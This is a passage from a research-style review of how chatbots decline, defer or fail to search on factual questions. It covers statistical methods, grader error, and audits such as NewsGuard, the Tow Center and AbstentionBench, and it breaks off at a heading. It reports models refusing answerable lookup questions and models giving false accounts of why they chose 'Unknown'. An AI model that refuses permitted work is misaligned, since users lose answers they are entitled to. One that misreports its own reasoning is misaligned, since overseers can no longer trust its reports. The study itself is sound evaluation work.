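The tester now removes the system prompt and repeats the test on the same 300 questions. The model defers 12 times, or 4%. If nothing else changed, the company's instructions account for 8 of the original 12 percentage points. The other 4 remain without them, so they must have another cause, most likely in the trained model. To find out which instruction is responsible for the 8 points, the tester has to delete sentences from the prompt one at a time.

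Before drawing this conclusion, the tester has to rule out chance. Comparing two separate samples of 300 would waste information, because each question appears in both conditions and some questions invite deferral more than others. It is better to see what happened to each question:

| | Defers without the prompt | Does not defer without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defers with the prompt | 9 | 27 | 36 |
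| Does not defer with the prompt | 3 | 261 | 264 |
| Total | 12 | 288 | 300 |

McNemar's test, which Ling and colleagues also used for their matched comparisons, is based only on the 30 questions whose result changed, because the other 270 give no information about the direction of the change. If the prompt made no difference, each of the 30 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a fair coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as the 27 to 3 seen here would be about 0.000008.

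The usual formula for the test is (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of questions that changed in each direction. Here it gives 24²/30 = 19.2, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In this example, the totals alone would have been enough to show significance. In the least favourable case, where no question drew a deferral in both conditions, b and c would have been 36 and 12, and the statistic would still have been 12.

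The size of the effect matters more than the p-value. A simple 95% interval for the paired difference is 8 points plus or minus 3.5, but it would be plus or minus 4.3 with different questions in each condition. To check the procedure, the tester can also run one condition twice. A large difference between the two runs would mean that something other than the prompt had changed.

### Checking the automated grader

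Two people could read the 600 replies of a small comparison in a day or so. For 4,800 replies, they will probably want another model to do the grading, and will then have to measure its errors. Overall agreement with human graders is a poor measure of those errors when deferrals are rare. In the example, a program that labelled every reply "not a deferral" would be right on 88% of the answerable questions while missing every deferral.

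*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead uses two error measures, which the tester estimates from replies that both people and the automated grader have labelled. Applied to deferrals, sensitivity is the share of true deferrals that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. Both affect the rate that the tester observes:

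observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, a true rate of 12% will appear as 13.4%, and a true rate of 4% as 6.5%. Subtracting (1 − specificity) from the observed rate and dividing the result by (sensitivity + specificity − 1) gives the true rate. If the grader's error rates are the same in both conditions, they shrink the difference between the conditions slightly, from 8 points to 7.

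Grader errors are more dangerous when they differ between conditions. Suppose the system prompt makes the model add more caveats but leaves the true deferral rate at 4%. The grader mistakes some of the caveated answers for deferrals, so its specificity falls from 97% without the prompt to 89% with it. The observed deferral rates will then be 6.5% without the prompt and 14.2% with it. The grader's errors alone produce this difference of nearly 8 points, which is about as large as the real effect in the worked example. McNemar's test can't detect the problem because it assumes the labels are correct.

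For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting a grader's error rates and justifying any decision to use one set of human labels for several models. The same applies when comparing two system prompts, so people should label a separate sample of replies from each prompt, without knowing which prompt produced them. A random sample of 200 replies would contain only about 24 true deferrals, and if the grader caught 22 of them, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 74% to 98%. People should therefore also label extra replies that the grader marked as deferrals, and the calculation has to give these less weight because they are over-represented.

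In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Arawjo advises researchers never to run a significance test directly on an automated grader's labels. For yes-or-no labels such as deferral, some risk of a false finding remains even when the grader agrees closely with people. In one of his demonstrations, a grader in "substantial agreement" with people produced a false result that looked highly significant. He recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to estimate the grader's average error and correct the result for it. His software for this, evalstats, requires at least 15 human-labelled replies and includes tests for paired comparisons. Arawjo also notes that developers rarely separate the replies they use to improve a grader from those they use to validate it. A tester who rewrites the grader's instructions after seeing its mistakes needs new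 replies to measure its accuracy.

### A published attempt to quantify laziness

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, set out to measure the behaviour that users call lazy. By this they mean cutting a reply short or carrying out only part of a request. They wrote three prompts: a question about quantum mechanics with several parts, a request for 8 to 10 challenges in aligning AI with human values, and a request for a 1,000-word essay on the economic effects of climate change. They gave these to OpenAI's GPT-4o and to DeepSeek models, first with the temperature at 0 and no further instruction, and then with an added instruction to be as detailed and lengthy as possible. They published these word counts:

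| Model and prompt | Words by default | Words when pushed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, quantum mechanics | 313 | 552 |
| GPT-4o, list of challenges | 299 | 269 |
| GPT-4o, 1,000-word essay | 326 | 988 |
| DeepSeek, quantum mechanics | 152 | 414 |
| DeepSeek, 1,000-word essay | 130 | 712 |

The GPT-4o essay is the clearest result. The model wrote 326 words when the user had asked for 1,000, but wrote 988 when pushed, so it could write an essay of the requested length. A forced-answer test uses the same reasoning. Ma and Liu conclude that laziness is pervasive, since no default reply met every requirement of its prompt.

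Their experiment is little help with lookup questions because it contains none. Its tasks include listing ten challenges of aligning AI and writing an essay on climate change, and no reference source contains the answer to either. They report incomplete answers, with missing sections or short replies, but did not count how often a model sent the user to another source.

The comparison also changed two things at once. Ma and Liu raised the temperature to about 0.7 when they added the instruction to write more, in case randomness allowed longer replies, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the instruction. Running each prompt four times, once for each combination of instruction and temperature, would have separated the two effects. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* has the same weakness. Its comparison of insistent users and confident assistants changed both the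 speaker and the wording, and the paper acknowledges that its design can't separate them.

GPT-4o wrote less when pushed for detail in one of the five comparisons, producing 269 words about the challenges, 30 fewer than by default. Ma and Liu interpret this as a bias toward brevity strong enough to override instructions. Random variation explains it at least as well, since they give one word count per condition and report no repeats or intervals. The essay results are too large to dismiss so easily, but they come from one prompt.

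Another problem is that the coverage scores evidently don't track how complete a reply is. The researchers computed them by searching each reply for expected keywords and possibly for paraphrases. GPT-4o's list of challenges scored 0.90 although, by their own count, it gave 5 of the 8 items. The quantum reply scored 0.70 and missed 2 of 5 topics. The paper reports no check of the scores against human labels. It offers the hypothesis that training on human feedback taught the models to be brief, but none of its experiments varied the training.

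### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Users who get a deferral often ask the chatbot why it did not answer. The model generates its explanation like any other text, by producing words that fit the conversation so far, and it has no record of what caused the earlier reply. The explanation may still sound like a confession, for example that the company wants to save money or that the model must not give outdated figures. The wording of the user's question, such as "Why are you being lazy?", can also supply part of the explanation.

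Ling and colleagues tested explanations of this kind. They took the logic problems on which models had chosen "Unknown" and asked the same models whether they had done so because they couldn't solve the problem or because nobody could. In 94.6% to 100% of cases, the models answered that nobody could. Every problem had an answer, so this explanation was always false, and the reruns had shown that the models could solve about a third of the problems. The choice was actually triggered by the presence of an extra option. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular", the models chose that word almost as often.

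The experiment was somewhat unfair to the models, since neither of the two explanations offered mentioned the extra option. It also used logic problems, whereas adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions had almost no effect. The result therefore can't show how often a chatbot's explanation of a deferral is wrong, but it shows that models can consistently give the same false explanation.

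Reading the model's visible reasoning is not a reliable shortcut either. Ling and colleagues used an automatic classifier to find the conclusion in the reasoning before each "Unknown" answer. When the reasoning favoured "true" or "false", it was correct only 52% of the time, no better than chance.

A model's explanation can still help the tester decide what to test. If the explanation cites a rule against giving figures that may be out of date, the tester can look for that rule in the system prompt, delete it and run the same questions again. If the deferral rate falls, that change, rather than the explanation, is evidence that the rule contributed to the deferrals. If the rate doesn't fall, the explanation was probably wrong.

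## How often chatbots decline or deflect factual questions

Several organisations have counted how often chatbots give no answer to factual questions, but most did not first check which questions each chatbot could have answered. The share of questions declined ranges from zero to more than half, depending on the chatbot, the year and the kind of question.

### Eight chatbots with web search

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025 by Columbia University's Tow Center, tested eight chatbots that can search the web. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every chatbot an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. That made 200 queries per chatbot and 1,600 in all. A Google search could answer these queries, because the researchers used only excerpts that brought up the original article in the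 first three results.

The eight chatbots received 200 queries each and together answered more than 60% incorrectly. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), only ChatGPT Search answered every query. It misidentified 134 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 replies. Microsoft's Copilot declined more queries than it answered, which means more than 100. The other six must each have declined at least once, and their error rates limit how often they could have done so. xAI's Grok 3 got 94% of its queries wrong, so it answered correctly or declined only about 12. DeepSeek named the wrong source 115 times, so it declined at most 85 times. Perplexity got 37% wrong, which gives a loose upper limit of 126 declines.

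The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more queries right than the free versions, but also more wrong. The Tow Center attributes this mainly to their tendency to give definite answers instead of declining.

Copilot's declines look unwarranted, because it should have had access to every article. It uses the same crawler (the program that collects web pages) as Microsoft's search engine Bing, and none of the 20 publishers blocked that crawler. But access does not guarantee a correct answer, as the other chatbots' errors show. The researchers ran each query only once and did not press Copilot after it declined, so the number of articles it could have identified is unknown.

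Google's Gemini declined some queries because the excerpt seemed to concern politics, and it suggested trying Google Search. This deferral came from a restriction on election topics. The researchers quote the message but don't report how often it appeared.

### Non-responses to questions about the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has audited leading chatbots since 2024, at first monthly and later quarterly. Each audit uses ten false claims circulating online. NewsGuard writes three prompts for each claim: a neutral one, a leading one that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious one designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). A reply can debunk the claim, repeat it, or do neither, which NewsGuard calls a non-response.

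The figures for August of both years come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the June figures from NewsGuard (2025), and the July figures from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). Some of the shares below were calculated by subtracting the published shares from 100%.

| Audit | Chatbots | Non-response | Repeats the claim | Debunks it |
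|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 31% | 18% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 11.5% | 28.5% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 0% | 35% | 65% |

In another NewsGuard audit from 2024, on Russian disinformation, chatbots refused to respond to a similarly high share of prompts, 144 of 570 (25%), according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*.

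NewsGuard attributes the fall to zero to the spread of web search. In 2024 the chatbots often cited a data cutoff or refused to discuss a sensitive topic, and a year later they searched the web and answered. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that developers had updated their chatbots to respond to more prompts. Citing a data cutoff instead of answering is close to the behavior users complain about, so the August 2024 figure probably includes some cases of that behavior.

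However, the 31% may include few ordinary questions. A third of the prompts are malicious, and according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the audits are partly meant to imitate foreign actors who use chatbots to produce propaganda. Refusing such a prompt is arguably the right response, although NewsGuard counts it as a failure. If the August 2024 audit used the same mix of prompts, refusals of malicious ones could account for all of the 31%. NewsGuard's remark about data cutoffs suggests that some of the unanswered prompts were ordinary questions, but the published rate isn't enough to determine how many.

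NewsGuard also calls the rise in false claims a "structural tradeoff" with the fall in non-responses. Its figures support this only in part. Between the two Augusts, debunks rose by 14 points and repeated claims by 17, so a little under half of the net fall in non-responses became correct answers. Between June and July 2025, non-responses and repeated claims both fell. The next month, repeated claims rose by 15 points while non-responses fell by only 5, so something else must have changed. The most likely cause is that NewsGuard tested different claims. The August audit also covered one fewer chatbot. July's 5% non-response rate amounts to about 16 of 330 replies, and a single chatbot, with its 30 prompts, could have produced all of them.

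Fewer figures are available for 2026. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January, but gives no public figure for non-responses. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) described a test with NewsGuard that used 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the narratives on average, so at most about a quarter of responses were non-answers.

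Public broadcasters ran a larger test with more ordinary questions. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), describes how journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. In the full report, the EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the replies, most often with sourcing. That figure measures the quality of replies, so it doesn't show how often the assistants refused to answer. A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists refusing legitimate news questions as a separate fault from others such as an over-confident tone.

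### "Not attempted" in closed-book tests

Closed-book benchmarks come closer to lookup questions. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of short questions, each with one agreed answer, and a grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Google researchers later published SimpleQA Verified, a smaller, corrected subset. AA-Omniscience, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions.

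OpenAI picked SimpleQA's questions partly because its own models had answered them wrongly, so they are harder than most of what people look up. A model with a high "not attempted" rate may be declining exactly the questions it would get wrong, rather than being reluctant to answer factual questions in general.

Suppose two models each answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first leaves 500 unattempted and gets 100 wrong, while the second attempts every question and gets 600 wrong. They have the same accuracy, but the second gives six times as many wrong answers. Now suppose a tester forces the first model to answer the 500 questions it skipped. If it gets 25 right, it had abstained on 25 of the 425 questions it could answer, or 6%. If it gets 250 right, it had abstained on 250 of 650, or 38%. The benchmark would report the same numbers of correct, wrong and unattempted answers in both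 cases, so only the forced answers can distinguish a model that mostly skips questions it can't answer from one that also skips many it can.

### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench*, from researchers at Meta, mainly tests for the opposite fault, answering when no definite answer is possible. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information, and others concern matters that are unknown or have changed since the model's training. The 20 models tested include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all several generations old by late 2026.

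The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of questions about things nobody knows to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed uncertainty while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. On questions whose answers had changed since training, the more accurate models tended to abstain less. These results suggest that models answer too often.

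The benchmark also contains answerable questions, which bear more directly on the complaint. To check for unnecessary abstention, the researchers measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that fall on questions labelled unanswerable. They found it generally high and concentrated on recall. But precision can be high even when a model makes a fair number of unwarranted abstentions. If a model abstains on 600 of 1,000 unanswerable questions and 100 of 1,000 answerable ones, its precision is 600/700, or 86%, even though it declined to answer one answerable question in ten. If the benchmark had a larger share of unanswerable questions, precision would be higher still.

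The automated grader adds some uncertainty, since it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. It counted some answers with caveats as abstentions, which would tend to lower precision. Precision was still high, which is modest evidence that these models did not often abstain without reason.

### How much the conversation matters

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (November 2026) found that models abstained at very different rates depending on what the conversation contained. The study used 830 research questions that require combining several facts, which makes them harder than lookup questions. For each of four open-weight models, the researchers kept the questions the model had answered wrongly from memory and asked them again without search tools. They gave the model either no passages, passages on the topic without the answer, or passages containing the answer. In most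 conditions, the conversation also included the model's earlier wrong answer.

Two of the models had similar accuracy but abstained at very different rates. When the passages contained the answer and the conversation contained no wrong answer, Qwen3.5 got 93.7% of its questions right and gpt-oss 94.9%. With no passages, Qwen3.5 abstained in 2.0% of its replies and gpt-oss in 29.0%. The comparison is imperfect because each model had its own set of questions, 285 for Qwen3.5 and 493 for gpt-oss. Both had already failed on these questions from memory, so gpt-oss's abstentions were mostly the better response. When the passages lacked the answer, Qwen3.5 abstained more often than gpt-oss (41.8% of replies against 31.9%), so neither model can be called more reluctant in general.

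Wording also affected abstention. The researchers presented the wrong answer either as a confident statement by the assistant ("The answer is …") or as a claim that an insistent user asked the model to confirm. For cases where the passages lacked the answer, the table shows the change in abstention, in percentage points, compared with no such message.

| Model | Confident assistant | Insistent user |
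|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | −6.7 | +41.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | −6.7 | +21.1 |
| Gemma | −31.9 | −1.5 |
| Nemotron | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The rise of 41.3 points for gpt-oss partly reflects the request to confirm. The instructions also told every model to give a concise answer "or state that you cannot determine it", which encourages abstention, so a chatbot without that instruction might abstain less. Still, the table shows that the same questions can produce very different abstention rates in one model and hardly any change in another, and a single published rate for "chatbots" averages over such differences.

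The study comes close to measuring unwarranted abstention when the passages contain the answer. In that condition, gpt-oss answered 468 questions correctly when nobody mentioned a wrong answer. When the user insisted on a wrong answer, it abstained on 34 of those questions, or 7.3%. It had the same passages both times, and its earlier correct answers showed that they were sufficient. Across all its questions in this condition, insistence raised its abstention rate from 0.4% to 8.3%, so chance explains little of the change.

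A smaller experiment in the study tested an instruction to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis and to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. With the instruction, Nemotron abstained in 13 of 72 replies, up from 2. Its correct answers fell from 31 to 29, and its wrong answers other than the proposed one fell from 27 to 15. Half of the 72 replies were to excerpts that didn't contain the answer, so many of the new abstentions were probably justified.

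Some non-answers have nothing to do with abstention. In the part of the study where models could search, Nemotron ended 118 of 203 completed runs without an answer that the scoring program could read. It returned no text in 92 of those runs, and in another 23 it gave an answer in bold type, which the program did not accept. Counting all 118 as reluctance would misclassify most of them.

### Do the counts rule out a general reluctance?

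There is little evidence that the chatbots of 2025 were reluctant to answer factual questions in general. A strong reluctance of this kind should appear in any large set of factual questions, but ChatGPT Search declined none of the Tow Center's 200 queries. If its true rate of declining such queries were 1.5%, the chance of seeing no refusals would be about 5%. NewsGuard (2025) found no non-responses from any of the ten chatbots it tested that August, and the models in *AbstentionBench* more often made the opposite error, answering when they should have abstained.

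Copilot is the exception, but it was one of the ten chatbots that answered everything in NewsGuard's August audit, six months after the Tow Center's test. Either Microsoft changed the product, or Copilot declined often only on tasks such as identifying an article from an excerpt. The second possibility matters for the complaint about rankings and figures, because a chatbot might answer most questions and still deflect those.

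These tests could easily miss a reluctance of that kind. None focuses on rankings, long lists or figures that change every year, where a model may be more likely to point to a source. A chatbot could debunk every false claim in an audit and still refer a user who asks for the ten largest ports to a trade journal. The tests of commercial chatbots also mostly ran with web search available, so they provide little evidence about the same chatbots with search off, when a data cutoff is a more plausible reason for not answering. One experiment in the November 2026 study had search off, but it used open-weight models rather than commercial chatbots.

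The high rates are also weak evidence of a general reluctance to answer. NewsGuard's 31% includes refusals of malicious prompts, and a large share of the "not attempted" responses in a closed-book benchmark may be to questions the model would have got wrong.

None of these studies counts deferrals to the user separately. The Tow Center's label "Not Provided" would cover both "I couldn't locate the article" and a suggestion to try Google. NewsGuard's non-responses and the abstentions in *AbstentionBench* also combine deferrals with other ways of not answering. The published rates are therefore only upper limits on how often chatbots defer. A chatbot that declined half its questions may have deferred on all of those or on none.

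## Whether chatbots search when they can

Non-responses disappeared from NewsGuard's audits, which NewsGuard attributed to the spread of web search. But a search tool helps only when the chatbot uses it. A user who asks for this year's figure from a chatbot that doesn't search may get last year's, or a suggestion to look it up. Searching too little is therefore one possible cause of the complaint that chatbots avoid lookup questions.

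### From question to sourced answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot with search turned on which ten ports handled the most containers in the first half of 2026. That period falls after the model's knowledge cutoff, so a good answer depends on six steps.

| Step | What can go wrong | What the user probably reads |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the need | The model treats an older ranking as current | Last year's list, with no warning |
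| Triggering the search | The model writes a caveat instead of a search request | A note that its figures may be old, with the name of a trade journal or an offer to search |
| Wording the query | The query leaves out the period or the word "container" | A ranking for another year, or one by tonnage |
| Choosing sources | The model relies on an outdated page | An old ranking with a link |
| Reading the sources | The model takes figures from the wrong column | A wrong ranking with a good link |
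| Answering | The model lists the pages it found but not what they contain | Links without the ten ports |

Failures at the second and last steps look like reluctance. A bad query or a poor source can too, if the model then reports that it found nothing. Otherwise the user gets a wrong answer and has no reason to think the chatbot avoided any work.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) gives real examples of models that searched but still made mistakes. Asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, a model searched for "OKF CEO" and named a later chief executive. Asked who was president of Mozambique in 1996, a model worded its query well but relied on a newspaper article from 1975. In another case, the model found a page that listed the 2024 Paris Olympics but gave Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Games.

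Chatbots differ in how many queries they send, how many pages they get back and which sites those pages come from. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users. When ChatGPT searched, it sent about three queries per prompt and got back about 14 pages for each. Claude sent fewer than two and got about nine. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results in ChatGPT and Grok but did not appear in Claude's at all. Different chatbots can therefore fail on the same question at different steps.

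### How often models search for newer facts

For the revised version of the paper, Kale tested four models through their APIs in August 2026. The test had 783 questions about facts from before the models' knowledge cutoffs and 288 present-tense questions about things that had changed since then, such as who holds an office. The models could search up to twice per question, and nothing in the prompt encouraged them to search.

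| Model | Older facts, correct without search | Older facts, correct with search | Newer facts, share searched | Newer facts, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 91.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 93.9% | 66.2% |

The models searched for most of the newer facts but still got roughly a third of the answers wrong. Kale's abstract reports accuracy below 70% for all four models, but GPT-5 scored slightly above 70%.

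Under-search explains the smaller part of these errors. When a model did not search for a newer fact, its answer was always wrong, so the share of questions it left unsearched can be compared directly with its error rate. For GPT-5 mini that is 12.5 points out of 31.6, or 40% of its errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it is 6.1 out of 33.8, or 18%. In the remaining cases the model searched and failed anyway. Two annotators sorted a sample of those failures and blamed the wording of the query for 39% to 47% of them, depending on the model, and poor sources for 40% to 53%. Misuse of good evidence came to 7% to 16%. (GPT-5's three percentages add up to 107, so at least one of them is wrong.)

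Kale also fetched the top two Google results for every newer question and gave the same models a summary of them. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. The models no longer decided whether to search, but the query and the search engine also changed. If each model had simply searched for every question, and done as well on the added searches as on its original ones, its accuracy would have been only 67% to 78%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than searching more often.

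Kale scored replies by matching them against accepted answers, so a suggestion to check a website counts as wrong, just as an outdated name does. The scores therefore can't show how many replies were deferrals. However, the models left 6% to 12.5% of the newer questions unsearched, so they can't have deferred without searching on more than that share.

Chatbots did better on same-day news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC reports in six languages. Average accuracy was 88.1%, ranging from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. With search switched off, the models got only 51% to 61% of the US and Canada questions right, so they must have been searching often and effectively when they could.

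The researchers also classified the 1,497 wrong answers, using three language models as annotators. In 38.8% of them the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in 32.7% it had used a source on the same topic that gave different details. It misread the right source in only 3.3%. The first group includes both searches that found nothing and cases where the chatbot never searched, so if the classification is right, at most 581 of the 12,600 replies (about 4.6%) were wrong because of a missing search.

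The conditions favoured the chatbots, though, because every question stated the day's date, which is a strong hint to search, and offered five possible answers. On the one day when the researchers also asked for answers without giving options, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower. The standard questions had no option for declining, so the study provides evidence about searching but very little about deferral.

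### The Maduro case and undisclosed routing

On 3 January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Wired asked several chatbots about it within hours, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Wired called such errors expected behaviour because the model's training data ended in September 2024. The Tow Center disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When it asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

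OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center concluded that the problem was routing, the automated process that determines whether a chatbot searches. Searching for every question would be slow and expensive, so the platforms rely on signals from the prompt and its context. Some of those signals have little to do with whether the answer is recent. A spokesperson for Perplexity, whose chatbot also denied the capture, told Wired that the question had been flagged as "likely fraud" and so received fewer computing resources.

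The comparison shows that the cutoff alone did not determine ChatGPT's answer, but it does not prove that routing did. The Tow Center asked two days later, when there was far more coverage to find. OpenAI could have changed the product in the meantime, and with only one reply from each occasion, the difference may be due to chance. The most plausible explanation is still that ChatGPT did not search the first time, because almost any news search on the day of the raid would have found reports of it.

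Outsiders can't check how a chatbot decides whether to search, because AI companies do not disclose it. According to CJR, the process probably changes constantly and varies between platforms. A separate program might make the decision, or the model itself might make it, guided by instructions in the system prompt. When Amani and colleagues swapped such instructions between OpenAI models, the number of searches changed, although the choice of model had a larger effect.

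The case is good evidence that ChatGPT searches too little, but it isn't an example of a model avoiding a lookup question, because ChatGPT gave a confident wrong answer.

### Searching too much

Models also search when it does not help. In Kale's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of the 783 older questions, although it had answered 243 of those correctly with search off. Searching corrected 295 answers and spoiled 33. For the other 353 it made no difference to whether the answer was right. (The corresponding counts for the other three models don't agree with their accuracy scores.)

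Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied this fault with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They measured it by the cost of each correct reply, counting an abstention as correct if the question had no answer:

tokens per correctness = (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) ÷ correct replies

A token is a word or part of a word, and the weights reflect typical prices. If a model writes 200 tokens, reads 1,200 and searches once, the reply costs 200 for writing, 300 for reading and 500 for the search, or 1,000 in total. If half of such replies are correct, the score is 2,000.

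Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and doubled the cost per correct reply, from 382 to 765. The higher cost doesn't by itself show that searches were wasted, because the formula also counts useful ones. The results for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, are better evidence of wasted searches. As the researchers raised the limit from 0 to 19 rounds of searching, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven rounds, while the cost kept rising.

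Xie and colleagues also report that search makes models worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions. The average rate of correct abstention, calculated from the nine models' individual scores, fell from 53.6% to 47.7% with search (the paper gives 54.7% as the average without search). Most of this fall comes from Hermes3-3B, a small model that dropped by 33 points. The other eight fell by only 2.5 points on average. Search seems to make most models slightly more willing to answer, including when they shouldn't, whereas users complain that models avoid answering.

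Models also overuse tools other than search. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to call tools even when they could answer directly. The paper's method for preventing this removed 38% of the calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7%, so a large share of the calls had added almost nothing to accuracy.

### Measuring both errors together

A model that always searches will never under-search, but it will over-search, so a low rate of either error means little without the rate of the other. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) measured both rates in five commercial products. It used 200 questions on textbook knowledge and 200 on facts from news stories of 17 and 18 November 2025, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "Not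 enough information to answer", which counts here as an abstention.

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched on only 2 of the 200 textbook questions, and Mistral Small on none. On the news questions, the three products behaved very differently:

| Outcome on news questions | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4 Fast | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched, correct | 77.0% | 77.5% | 19.9% |
| Searched, abstained | 12.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
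| Searched, wrong | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Did not search, correct | 5.5% | 5.5% | 22.0% |
| Did not search, abstained | 2.0% | 3.5% | 47.1% |
| Did not search, wrong | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10.5% |

Mistral Small comes closest to fitting the complaint that models avoid lookup questions. It abstained without searching on 90 of 191 questions (47%), even though it had a search tool and 38 of its 39 searches led to the correct answer. Without the tool, it abstained on 43% of the news questions, so having one hardly changed how often it abstained. Many of the 90 abstentions were probably unwarranted, although the questions it searched may have been easier to look up.

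The setup may have contributed to Mistral Small's result. The prompt told the model to search only for current information or obscure facts. Grok 4 Fast received the same instruction and still searched on about 90% of the news questions, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the result. GPT-5 mini didn't receive the instruction because of a coding error. The setup also used a second model call, which didn't include the question, to convert each of Mistral Small's written replies into one of the five options. This step could have turned some incomplete replies into abstentions.

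The models also searched more often when a question contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", as more than half of the news questions did. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the questions with a cue and 82% of those without, Grok 4 Fast on 99% and 77%, and Mistral Small on 34% and 2%. Pathirage and Srijomkwan did not test the same question with and without a cue, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Still, adding "as of this month" to a question with no cue, such as "What are the ten largest ports in the world?", may well trigger a search that the plain question would not.

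Amani and colleagues found even wider differences when they sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models through their APIs. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. They then reran those prompts with search off and had a language model score the factual accuracy of both replies out of 5. GPT-5.3-chat scored 3.50 with search and 2.81 without, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. This suggests that many of Claude's searches were unnecessary, though the scores are rough, coming within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time.

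Models scored higher on the prompts where they did not search, and the researchers also concluded from this that models judge well when they can do without search. The scores don't support that conclusion, because those prompts may have been easier. To detect under-search, the researchers would have had to rerun them with a forced search.

Whether a model overuses or underuses tools can also depend on the task. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made unnecessary tool calls in 38.2% of arithmetic cases. On a set of factual questions, it more often made the opposite error, omitting a needed call in 17.9% of cases and making an unnecessary one in 13.2%. These tool calls were not web searches, but the reversal is a reason to test lookup questions separately.

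Studies of questions that take several steps report high rates of under-search, but the rates depend heavily on how it is defined. *Search Wisely* (2025) counts every error in a step without a search as under-search and finds rates of 63% and 34% for two research models. Some of those errors may come from faulty reasoning that no search would have prevented. *MetaRAG* (2026) counts only cases where the model clearly should have searched again before giving its final answer, and still finds rates of 35.6% for one training method and 30.1% for an improved one. Searching more improved accuracy only slightly in its experiments. A version trained only to avoid under-search made 2.56 searches per question and got 42.4% right, compared with 1.33 searches and 41.3% for a version trained only to avoid over-search.

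### How much of the complaint under-search explains

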